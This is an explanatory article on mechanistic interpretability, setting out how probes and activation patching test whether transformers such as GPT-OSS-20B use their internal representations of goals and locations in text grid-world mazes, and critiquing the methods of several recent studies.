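# Testing by activation patching whether transformers use their representations of goals and locations

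## What does it mean for a transformer to represent a goal or a location?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many systems that handle images or play board games. When a transformer navigates a maze or describes a picture, the numbers it computes often contain information about where things are, such as which cell the agent is on, where the goal is, or which square holds the queen. Researchers can often extract this information, but the network may not use it to produce its answer. One common way to find out is activation patching, in which researchers copy internal states from one run of the network into another and observe the output. People say that a network "represents" a goal or a location both when the information is merely present and when it affects the output. Distinguishing these two cases requires some idea of where information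 can be stored in a transformer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer after another. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the ordinary kind, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that for token number i at layer l

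```
vector(i, l) = vector(i, l-1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)
```

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is the vector's value at one token and one layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

Attention is the only way information gets from one token to another. Each attention part has several heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token. The larger the product, the more of that earlier token's value the head adds to the current token's stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "Michael Jordan plays". One head copies information about "Michael"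 to the token "Jordan", where MLPs combine the two names and add associated facts, including basketball. A second head copies the result to the last token, and the network predicts "basketball". The original information stays at the earlier tokens. A transformer can make many such copies. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens.

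An attention head can read other tokens' representations only as they stand at its own layer, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If the network does not compute a fact at the goal's token until layer 12, a head in layer 5 cannot copy that fact to other tokens.

Tokens don't have to be text. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network of the chess engine Leela, a 15-layer transformer in which each of the board's 64 squares is one token. Each token can attend to all the others, not just earlier ones, and the network scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Such systems appeal to experimenters because each location has its own token,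 known in advance.

### A grid world in text

One can do the same for a language model by writing the world out so that each cell takes up exactly one token. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with MiniGrid, a standard environment of simple two-dimensional mazes. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token. Each layer has 32 alternative MLPs, and a router selects four of them for each token. The description above still applies, because all the MLPs in a layer take their input from the same residual stream and add their output to it.

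The prompt explains the symbols, asks for the shortest route and ends with the current grid. A small grid in that format looks like this:

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0 # # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ # _ #
2 # _ # _ _ _ #
3 # _ _ A _ G #
4 # # _ # _ _ #
5 # _ _ _ _ # #
6 # # # # # # #
```

Here # is a wall, _ an open cell, A the agent and G the goal. The agent is at row 3, column 3, the goal is at row 3, column 5, and the single best move is RIGHT. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning, then answers UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. The environment carries out the move, leaving the agent in place if it would hit a wall, and gives the model the new grid. Arghal and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and had six different wall densities. They showed the model the whole grid because hiding cells would have made the task depend on memory and guesswork too, and the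 model did badly when they tried it.

With the whole grid visible, the model does the task fairly well. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids, and rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. A model that heads for the G wherever the G is must be getting information from that symbol to its answer by some path, but we can't tell from its behaviour which activations carry that information.

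A location here means a place in the environment, such as row 3, column 5, and a token position means a place in the input sequence. The two are easy to confuse when each cell has its own token, but adjacent locations need not be adjacent in the sequence. Counting only cell symbols, the G above is number 27 of 49 and the open cell directly below it is number 34. In a 15×15 grid, vertical neighbours are fifteen cells apart. Adding a sentence to the instructions changes every cell's token position but not its location.

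More importantly, information about a location may be stored at a token that doesn't represent a location, such as the last token before the answer or a token in the reasoning text, where the model may write down the goal's coordinates. GPT-OSS-20B might relay information this way because, in alternate layers, its attention reaches back only 128 tokens. A 15×15 grid has 225 cells, so in those layers the end of the prompt can't attend directly to the upper rows, and once the reasoning runs past 128 tokens, the answer can't attend directly to any of the grid. Information about the G must then travel through the layers with full attention or through tokens in between.

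### The marked goal and the pursued goal

The G in the grid is a mark in the input, but "goal" also means what a system is trying to bring about, and the two can differ. *Introducing Project Telos*, a post from the team behind the grid experiments, describes an imagined agent that reliably reaches the goal square until the experimenters transpose the grid, which moves the goal square. The agent still walks to the old square, because it was heading for that particular location all along and the mark only happened to be there.

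Arghal and colleagues found a milder case in GPT-OSS-20B. They placed a useless key in a maze without doors. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Nothing in the prompt marked the key as the goal, and they conjecture that the model learned from games to associate keys with progress. But a pull towards keys is far from a settled aim of having them, and the agent in the doorless maze reached the real goal 98.9% of the time.

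An agent that goes the wrong way may have the wrong objective, a mistaken picture of the grid, or the right picture but no ability to plan a route. According to the paper's lay summary, these failures can look much the same from outside, so behaviour alone often cannot distinguish them.

The patching experiments concern the goal marked G in the prompt. Researchers move the G to another cell and test whether the network's information about the G's location affects the next move. If it does, a fact about the input influences the action. This must be true if the model is pursuing the G, but it isn't enough to show that the model is doing so. It doesn't establish what the model would do under different instructions, or in a maze where the prompt named no goal.

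### Over dimensions, over tokens, over layers

GPT-OSS-20B could hold the information that the goal is at row 3, column 5 without storing it in any single number or activation.

Within one activation, the information can be spread over many of the 2,880 dimensions. Researchers usually suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction. When the feature is present, many of the numbers shift together in fixed proportions, and projecting the vector onto that direction measures the feature's strength. Heads and MLPs can write to some directions and leave others alone, which is why *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens the residual stream to an addressable memory. But the encoding may be more complicated, with no single direction for "goal in column 5". Swapping the entire vector works in either case, but it also swaps everything else the vector encodes.

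Information can also spread over tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) shows this in vision-language models, which take images and text together, using pictures that conflict with what a model would expect from its training. Many patching studies of language models replace activations only at the last token. Here, patching the whole sequence worked but patching the last token did not, because the visual information was spread across many image tokens. The researchers then patched the text and image tokens separately in nine models, with 100 samples for each. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. Patching only the image tokens kept nearly the full effect in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, but only 70% of it in Qwen2-VL. The researchers suggest that Qwen2-VL moves some visual information onto text tokens. If so, patching that information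 alone has almost no effect, but the full effect requires it, so we can't work out what a group of tokens contributes by adding up the effects of patching each one alone. In the grid world, the tokens to test would be the G's own token, the tokens of nearby cells, the reasoning text and the last few tokens before the answer.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information about the G can be present at its token from the first layer to the last, and attention heads at any layer can copy it to other tokens. If a researcher replaces the activation at the G's token only at layer 15, that token carries the new information from then on. But later tokens may have already copied the old information in earlier layers, and the replacement does not change those copies. Arghal and colleagues came to think that the relevant information in GPT-OSS-20B is "distributed across layers" in this way.

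### Present, used and steerable

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed what neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists mean by "representation" and found no single meaning that suited all three fields. Some researchers require only that an internal state carry information. Others want the information to be relevant to the task and in a format that a later stage could use, and still others want the system to actually use it. The paper gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. A brain state that records the walls' texture in fine detail carries information, but this is no use to the rat unless climbing out becomes an option. Even when information is relevant and in a convenient format, the system may not use it.

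*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter and sets three conditions. The activations must correlate with the property, the model must use that correlation to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. The last condition matters in practice because it means that someone could in principle set the activations to a false value. Experiments on goals and locations have to distinguish three similar conditions: whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, and whether it is steerable, meaning that editing it moves the output to an answer the experimenter chose.

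The standard test for presence is a probe, a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict some fact, such as which cell holds the goal, from a model's activations. The model stays fixed while the probe is trained.

Activation patching tests whether a transformer uses a representation. It replaces activations in one run of the model, the recipient run, with those from another, the donor run, whose input differs in the fact being tested. If the output then moves towards the donor run's answer, the replaced activations affect that answer.

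Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probing and activation patching on one small network and found that the two tests can disagree in either direction. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes, each aligned exactly with the image patches. The network produces its answer from an extra token, CLS. In one example, they compared a picture of shapes A and B with a picture of A alone. A looks the same in both, but when they put the middle-layer activation at A's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the answer changed from 1 to 2. Something about the total had reached A's token, although probes could recover the count there only poorly. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens changed nothing. Probe accuracy on the CLS token also passed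 90% by the middle layers, but patching it had an effect only in the final ones. They saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. With more shapes the effects were less tidy, and patching one shape's token from a three-shape picture could change the answer from 1 to 2 rather than 3. This is a toy network on a simple task, but one case is enough to refute the assumption that a network must be using whatever can be decoded from it.

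A failed patch at one site shows that changing that site was not enough to change the answer. It does not prove that the information is unused or somewhere else, although *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, says that if the output stays the same then the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". In the middle layers of Huang and Chang's network, the CLS token contains the count even though patching it does not change the answer. They tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to CLS from the other tokens, so whatever the experimenter puts there does not last. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other ways a patch can mislead: several circuits may do the same job, the donor's activation may not fit the recipient's context, or the behaviour may depend on a subspace that extends over more than one activation.

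Steerability is distinct from use. A model may use its information about the goal's location even though no edit tried so far redirects the agent, because copies of the old information survive at other tokens and layers. A successful edit can also be uninformative. Replacing every activation at every token and layer would make any transformer produce the donor run's output, even one with no goal representation. The fewer activations the experimenter had to replace, the more a successful patch tells us about where and in what form the model represents the goal's location.

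## What can probes read about the agent and the goal?

Most of what researchers know about how GPT-OSS-20B represents goals and locations comes from probes. Arghal and colleagues trained separate probes on their grid-world runs to reconstruct the grid, estimate the distance to the goal, and predict the agent's next moves.

### Reconstructing the grid

The researchers call the reconstructed grid a cognitive map, a term from older research on how rats find their way through mazes. To make one, they first run the model on a prompt and save its activations at layers 7, 15 and 23 for the last three tokens before the reasoning begins. These tokens are a marker that closes the user's message, a marker that opens the next one, and the word "assistant". They belong to the chat template, the fixed text around each message, and none of them is part of the grid. The researchers also save activations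 at the same layers for the template tokens between the reasoning and the answer.

They then attach the coordinates of one cell to the activation and train the probe to predict what that cell contains:

```
input:   [activation, x, y]
output:  agent, goal, wall, open or padding
```

The researchers use the padding label to extend smaller grids to 15×15, so one probe works for every grid size. Each activation therefore yields 225 training examples, which differ only in their coordinates and labels. To map a new grid, the researchers query the trained probe at each pair of coordinates and record the most probable label.

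Arghal and colleagues tried a linear probe and an MLP with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Using layer-15 activations from before the reasoning, the MLP labelled about 70% of cells correctly across grid sizes. Its accuracy was highest on 11×11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with only 39.1% for the linear probe. They take this as a sign that the model encodes its environment non-linearly.

The form of the linear probe gives a simpler explanation. Its score for a label c is

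```
score(c) = w_c · activation + u_c x + v_c y + b_c
```

Within one grid, the activation stays the same while the coordinates change, so the first term is the same for every cell. Each label's score is then a plane over x and y, and each label can have the highest score in at most one region with straight edges. Walls and open cells alternate throughout a maze, so a probe of this form could not reproduce the layout even if the model stored each cell's content in a separate direction. The MLP can combine the activation with the coordinates, so it does not have this limit.

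*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead gave a linear probe a separate output for each cell. On 5×5 grids, also with GPT-OSS-20B, the probe labelled 96.3% of cells correctly from the last prompt token alone, and got all 25 right in 72.2% of cases. The task was easier because the grids were small, the only labels were free, obstacle and not yet seen, and the prompt kept a running record of the cells seen so far. The two results are not directly comparable, but a linear probe can clearly recover a whole map from this model in some settings, so the 39.1% is weak evidence for a non-linear code.

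The probe's performance also differed widely between labels, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Depending on grid size, the MLP correctly labelled between 83% and 99% of true goal cells (its recall) and between 72% and 100% of true agent cells. Its precision, the share of "goal" and "agent" labels that were correct, was low because it gave these labels to several neighbouring cells at once. It also often missed walls. When the researchers kept only the most probable cell for the agent and for the goal, exact hits became rarer as the grids grew, but the average error stayed under two steps along rows and columns (the Manhattan distance), even at 15×15. On 11×11 grids, information about the goal was already present at layer 7. The agent and goal labels were more precise at layer 15, and the whole map was worse again at layer 23.

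### What a blurred map means

Arghal and colleagues interpret the blur around the agent and goal as uncertainty in the model's representation of the grid. Some of the blur probably comes from how they trained the probe. Each grid has one goal and many walls, so they repeated examples of the rarer labels until every label was equally common. Suppose an activation narrows the goal down to nine cells, all equally likely. A probe trained on the natural proportions would label none of them as the goal, since each is eight times as likely to be something else. If the training data contain every goal example 60 times, the odds at each of the nine cells become 60 to 8 in favour of the goal, so the probe labels all nine as the goal, with perfect recall and 11% precision.

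Probes trained on a single grid size support this suspicion. They had higher precision for the agent and goal than the general probe, but much lower recall on grids of 11×11 and larger. The model was the same in both cases, so the amount of blur depends at least partly on the probe.

A blurred map also does not show where in the token sequence the model keeps its information. Suppose the G is at row 3, column 5, and the probe also labels row 3, column 4 as goal. The probe's input is the activations at the end of the prompt, not those at the token for row 3, column 4, and the coordinates only specify which cell the researchers are asking about. The extra label means that this probe could not determine from those activations which of the two cells holds the goal. The G's own token might carry the exact location while the template tokens carry a rough copy. The tokens of neighbouring cells might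 carry something about the goal too, but researchers would have to probe or patch those tokens to find out.

Searching for the goal among the grid tokens requires probes trained on grid tokens, so a probe trained at another position could not simply be reused. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token of a text, applied them to every token, and kept the highest score. This was worse than reading the last token in every case, presumably because activations at other tokens have different averages and spreads.

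### Before and after the model reasons

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probed the same model in a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. The layout was fixed, with 39 walkable cells, and the goal never moved, so the location probe concerns only the agent. The probe was an MLP that read three tokens together, the last three of either the prompt or the reasoning. Before reasoning, it identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time, compared with 2.56% for guessing, and came within one cell 95.5% of the time. After reasoning, these figures fell to 13.1% and 60.8%.

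| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of each cell (accuracy) | 75% | 60% | Arghal and colleagues |
| Agent's exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% | Okcu and colleagues |
| Agent's cell, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% | Okcu and colleagues |
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% | Okcu and colleagues |
| Distance to the goal (MLP, mean error) | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps | Arghal and colleagues |
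| The agent's next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | Arghal and colleagues |

After reasoning, the surroundings become harder to decode and the next move becomes easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations around the choice of action. That may be right, but the probes cover only a few tokens at the end of the text. Layers with full attention can still attend to the grid in the prompt, so the last tokens need not encode the map accurately.

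Okcu and colleagues found some evidence that the model can retrieve more than their probes find. For 15 states, they asked the model in separate runs whether the cell on each side of the agent was a wall, and it was right every time. Probes on the activations from the original decisions were right between 73.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. In three other cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. However, a direct question may prompt the model to work out something that it ignored when choosing its move.

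Their study also shows how much a probe's measured accuracy depends on the choice of test data. No state in their test set had appeared in training, where a state consists of the agent's cell, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Of the 3,194 steps in their data, 762 were in unseen states. The probes for cell, key and door were all correct, both before and after reasoning, in 2,465 of all the steps. Since the location probe found the exact cell in only 13.1% of unseen cases after reasoning, the probes must have been entirely correct in at least 97% of the steps in familiar states, which they had all but memorised. If the researchers had split the data by step, so that the same states appeared in both the training and test sets, they might have reported nearly perfect decoding of the agent's location.

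### Distances and plans

The distance probe of Arghal and colleagues uses an activation to predict the length of the shortest route to the goal, so it needs no coordinates. The MLP's average error was 3.16 steps before reasoning and 2.67 after it, and the linear probe's was 3.40 and 3.13. Without the coordinate problem, the linear probe does almost as well as the MLP on average error. After reasoning it also has a higher R², 0.47 compared with 0.36, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the mean. The MLP's R² fell from 0.40 to 0.36 after reasoning even though its average error improved, which can happen when most errors shrink but a few large ones grow. Support for the claim that reasoning gives the model a more accurate idea of the distance therefore depends on the measure.

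Luo and colleagues used a linear probe to decode the distances from every cell of their 5×5 grids to the goal at once. At cells where a known obstacle forces a detour, the probe was much more accurate than the Manhattan distance. The activations must therefore contain information about the obstacles as well as the goal.

The plan decoder predicts the agent's next ten moves, good or bad. It takes the activations of three tokens, compresses each from 2,880 numbers to 1,024, and passes them to a small transformer with ten learned query vectors, one for each future step. Each query attends to the three tokens, and a final layer turns the result into probabilities for the four possible moves.

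The decoder predicts all ten moves at once. If it produced one move at a time, it could use its own earlier predictions and continue RIGHT, RIGHT with another RIGHT, even if the model's activations held only the first move. The one-shot design removes that input, but the query for step 3 can still read the first move from the activations and repeat it, because the decoder has learned from its training data that agents often keep moving in the same direction.

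Arghal and colleagues count a prediction of N moves as correct only if all N match. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time for one move and 0.1% for five. Their best decoder, which had two layers, predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of cases using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it. The later activations gave better predictions for up to four moves, but the earlier ones did better from five moves on, with 7.3% correct for five moves and 3.8% for seven. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off in which reasoning makes information about the next move clearer but information about the longer route less clear. However, 7.3% of a 300-run test set is at most 22 runs, so the claim about longer routes rests on little data.

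It isn't clear that the decoder finds a plan. If the activations only encode that the goal is up and to the right, a probe can predict several moves from that. Wrong predictions are also hard to interpret. When Okcu and colleagues forced GPT-OSS-20B to answer at the last checkpoint, it gave the move it eventually made in all 1,276 decisions, so it had settled on its move by the end of the reasoning. If the same holds in the simpler grids, the plan decoder gets a third of first moves wrong even though the model has already chosen them.

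### Combining several tokens

Information about the goal may be spread over several tokens, so a probe's results also depend on how it combines them. Okcu and colleagues concatenated their three activations. This preserves all the information, including which token it came from, but the input grows quickly, from 8,640 numbers for three tokens to 648,000 for all the cells of a 15×15 grid. With that many inputs and only a few thousand examples, a probe can easily memorise its training data.

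Pooling keeps a probe's input small by averaging activations over tokens. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) averaged the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B over all input tokens. Linear regressions on these averages predicted the agent's and the goal's cells in 5×5 grids without walls, and at every layer they beat regressions trained on shuffled labels. But an average does not record which token contributed what. If a prompt draws the grid with one token per cell, moving the G only swaps two symbols, and the average of the tokens' initial vectors stays the same. The goal's location can appear in the average only after the layers have combined each symbol with its position. If the prompt gives coordinates instead, moving the goal changes the digits, so the average differs from the start. This may be why Martorell's regressions worked best around layer 10 for drawn grids but around layer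 5 for coordinates and prose descriptions.

Regressions trained on one grid format mostly failed on the others. Martorell warns that many units that correlate with location in a single format probably reflect the wording of the prompt. The probes on GPT-OSS-20B could also reflect wording, since each study used only one format.

Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The probe learns a query vector q, and each token's activation h_i gets a weight that depends on its match with q:

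```
weight_i = exp(q · h_i) / sum over j of exp(q · h_j)
pooled   = sum over i of weight_i × h_i
```

The cross-attention in the plan decoder extends this idea to ten queries, so the predictions for steps 1 and 8 can rely on different tokens. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), pooling can recover information that no single token retains. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), probes with attention pooling recognised combinations of colour and shape more accurately than probes with plain averaging. But the directions from plain averaging steered the models better than those from attention pooling without regularisation, so the most accurate probe for decoding a fact may not be the most useful for changing it.

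### When the probe does the work

If the activations encode the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls, a powerful enough probe could work out the shortest route itself. Researchers would then find a distance or a plan that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

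Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random answers. Their probes identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, which a probe can only memorise. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the MLP and 26.0 for the linear probe. With only 10 hidden units, the MLP still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Hewitt and Liang concluded that MLP probes with hundreds or a thousand hidden units are too large. The cognitive-map probe has 1,024 hidden units, and Arghal and colleagues report no control task for it.

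Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that the probe itself could learn little. The paper's explanation is that a representation can help with a random task too. Each word's random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain. The same would happen with a scrambled map that replaces every goal location with another, randomly chosen one. If the activations contain the goal's exact location, a probe can also learn the scrambled map, and its selectivity will be low even though the information is there.

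For a map, a simpler baseline may be more useful. The outer edge of these grids is always wall (40 of the 121 cells in an 11×11 grid), and the probe receives the coordinates as input, so it can learn the edge without using the activation. Luo and colleagues checked for this kind of regularity by always guessing the most common label for each location, which got about 61% of cells right in their grids but never a whole map. The MLP's 75.7% needs a similar baseline.

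The goal's location may also be partly predictable from the agent's, for instance if the two usually start far apart. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a state's place in a chain of reasoning similarly helps to predict its label, so the paper controls for this by shuffling the true labels among states at the same place. In a grid world, one could shuffle the goals among grids in which the agent is at the same location. Any accuracy that remains after the shuffle comes from the agent's location.

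For distances, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) suggests training a second probe on shuffled targets and reporting how much lower the first probe's error is, as a fraction of the second's. If the probe trained on shuffled distances were off by 5 steps, an error of 3.16 steps would be a 37% reduction.

Arghal and colleagues tested one version of the worry, for the plan decoder. If the decoder were solving the maze itself, they argued, a larger decoder should do better. They tried one, two and four layers, and the two-layer decoder beat the four-layer one after the agent had reasoned. This counts somewhat against the worry, but a larger decoder can also do worse because it overfits, and they had only 3,000 training runs.

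### Wrong moves that fit the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues used the cognitive map to study the agent's mistakes. At each step, they placed the agent and the goal at their most probable cells, computed the optimal moves on the decoded map, and compared these with the agent's actual move. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. This share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

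Some of this agreement must be coincidence. In the 7×7 grid shown earlier, the agent is at row 3, column 3, the goal is at row 3, column 5, and the only optimal move is RIGHT. If the probe misplaces the goal by one cell, at row 2, column 5, UP becomes optimal too, and an agent that wrongly went UP would seem to be following its map. Moving the decoded goals at random by the same distances and counting again would show how often this happens by chance, but Arghal and colleagues give no such figure. In a full maze, each cell has only one best move, so even an unrelated map would make a given wrong move optimal roughly a quarter of the time, not far below 37.4%.

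The researchers also made the reverse comparison. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were optimal in the true grid at 7×7 and 61.1% at 15×15. So when a move conflicts with the decoded map, the map is usually wrong, and the agent apparently had better information than the probe recovered. The researchers tried to allow for blur in the decoded maps by considering the 3, 5 or 10 most probable cells for the agent and goal. The agent's moves then fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it is optimal for any of the candidates, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it.

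Okcu and colleagues used the probe's whole probability distribution instead. They estimated how much the agent values each state from its past choices, then calculated how much expected value its move gives up compared with the best single move under the decoded probabilities. In unseen states this gap shrank from 0.316 before reasoning to 0.199 after it, so the moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, even though the decoded probabilities became more spread out. The result depends on rather weak estimates of value, which predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. The researchers also fitted the values separately for before and after reasoning.

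Luo and colleagues found a different pattern of errors. They trained a linear probe to estimate how good each of the four moves is, given what the agent has seen so far. In 37.5% of states, GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move although the probe ranked the best one first. Both were wrong in only 0.2% of states. So when the model made a mistake, information about which move was best was almost never missing. The agent in this task saw only the cells next to it, so the two studies may involve different kinds of failure. Because the probe was trained on correct answers, it may also have combined facts that the model had not yet put together.

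Even a perfect match between maps and moves would only be a correlation. A confusing layout could independently cause errors in both the model's planning and the probe's map. The model's next move could also influence the map. The activations before reasoning already contain some information about that move, and since the agent usually heads towards the goal, a probe can learn to use the move as a clue to where the goal is. When the model is about to go UP by mistake, such a probe would place the goal too high, and the mistake would look optimal on the map. Arghal and colleagues therefore also tried activation patching, because separating these explanations requires changing the information about the goal inside the model and observing the move.

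## How is a patching experiment on a moved goal carried out?

To test whether GPT-OSS-20B uses its information about the goal, researchers have to change that information and as little else as possible. They start with a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ only in the fact under test. Here is the 7×7 grid from earlier, next to a copy with the goal on the other side of the agent:

```
    recipient                donor
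  0 1 2 3 4 5 6          0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0 # # # # # # #        0 # # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ # _ #        1 # _ _ _ # _ #
2 # _ # _ _ _ #        2 # _ # _ _ _ #
3 # _ _ A _ G #        3 # G _ A _ _ #
4 # # _ # _ _ #        4 # # _ # _ _ #
5 # _ _ _ _ # #        5 # _ _ _ _ # #
6 # # # # # # #        6 # # # # # # #
```

The best move is RIGHT in the left-hand grid and LEFT in the right-hand grid. The researchers copy activations from the model's run on the right-hand prompt (the donor) into its run on the left-hand prompt (the recipient), at the same token positions and layers. If the model then answers LEFT, even though the recipient prompt shows the goal on the right, the copied activations were enough to change its answer.

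### Choosing the pair

Arghal and colleagues used only pairs of grids whose optimal moves did not overlap. With the G moved to row 2, column 5, for example, UP and RIGHT would both be optimal, so an agent that went RIGHT after the patch could be heading for either goal. Arghal and colleagues also required the model to choose an optimal move on both grids before any patching, since otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that the model could not solve the maze. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) patched models that complete short stories about family relationships, and kept a pair whenever the model's two answers differed, even if both were wrong. That rule keeps more pairs, but requiring optimal moves excludes few on 7×7 grids, because the model nearly always makes them there.

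Moving the goal changes two tokens: the 27th cell symbol changes from G to an open cell, and the 23rd from an open cell to G. Replacing only the initial vector of the 23rd would give the model a grid with two goals, and replacing only that of the 27th would give it a grid with none. The tokens before the 23rd cell symbol are the same in both prompts and can attend only to each other, so their activations are the same and patching them has no effect.

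The agent's symbol is number 25 in the sequence, after the G in the donor run and before it in the recipient run. The agent's token can therefore attend to the G only in the donor run. Which tokens can hold information about the goal depends on reading order, so a patch that works in one direction may fail in the other. Arghal and colleagues patched their pairs in both directions.

They also ran a control on pairs where the best move should stay the same. For instance, if the donor's goal were at row 4, column 5, the best move would still be RIGHT, so a patch that changed the answer would have disrupted something other than the goal.

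### The patched run

Write donor(i, l) for the vector of token i after layer l in the donor run, where layer 0 is the token's initial vector. The researchers choose a site S, which is a set of pairs (i, l). The patched run then follows two rules:

```
patched(i, l) = donor(i, l)                                     if (i, l) is in S
patched(i, l) = patched(i, l-1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)   otherwise
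```

The attention and MLP parts take their inputs from the patched run, so a replaced vector affects everything the network later computes from it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patch in much the same way, as a list of token positions and layers with a replacement vector for each.

Suppose S contains cell symbols 23 and 27 at layer 15. The recipient run is an ordinary run for 15 layers. Then the researchers overwrite the two vectors, and the remaining nine layers continue from there. Any head that attends to one of these cells now reads the donor's version, while all the other tokens start layer 16 with vectors computed from the left-hand grid. If the model answers LEFT, the two vectors were sufficient to redirect it. If it answers RIGHT, they were not. UP or DOWN would mean that the patch did something, but not what the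 donor's goal predicts. (Smaller effects, which leave the answer unchanged, require a finer measure.)

One such run provides little evidence. *PatchLens* notes that researchers usually repeat the experiment across layers, token positions and prompt pairs. Arghal and colleagues tried four sets of tokens: the whole grid, only the changed cells, the template tokens before the reasoning, and those after it. They patched each set at layers 7, 15 and 23 separately and then at all layers together.

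This procedure assumes that position 27 represents the same cell in both runs, which is true here because each cell takes up one token. When two prompts differ in length, the researchers have to decide which positions correspond. The notation in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) allows an activation from one position in the donor run to replace one at a different position in the recipient run.

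### From drug trials to language models

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how a cause produces its effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their health, so the drug has both a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

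Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads in language models, mainly GPT-2, as mediators of gender bias. In their example, "he" was 0.14 times as probable as "she" after "The nurse said that" and 13.1 times as probable after "The man said that". To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". This is activation patching under another name. It is easier than a drug trial because the same network can process both sentences, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

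In 2020, Geiger and others introduced a similar technique, the interchange intervention, and used it to test precise hypotheses about what an activation encodes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose one of its activations encodes the sum of the first two. If researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace that activation with its value from a run on 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Without any intervention, the network would output 6 for the first input and 15 for the second.

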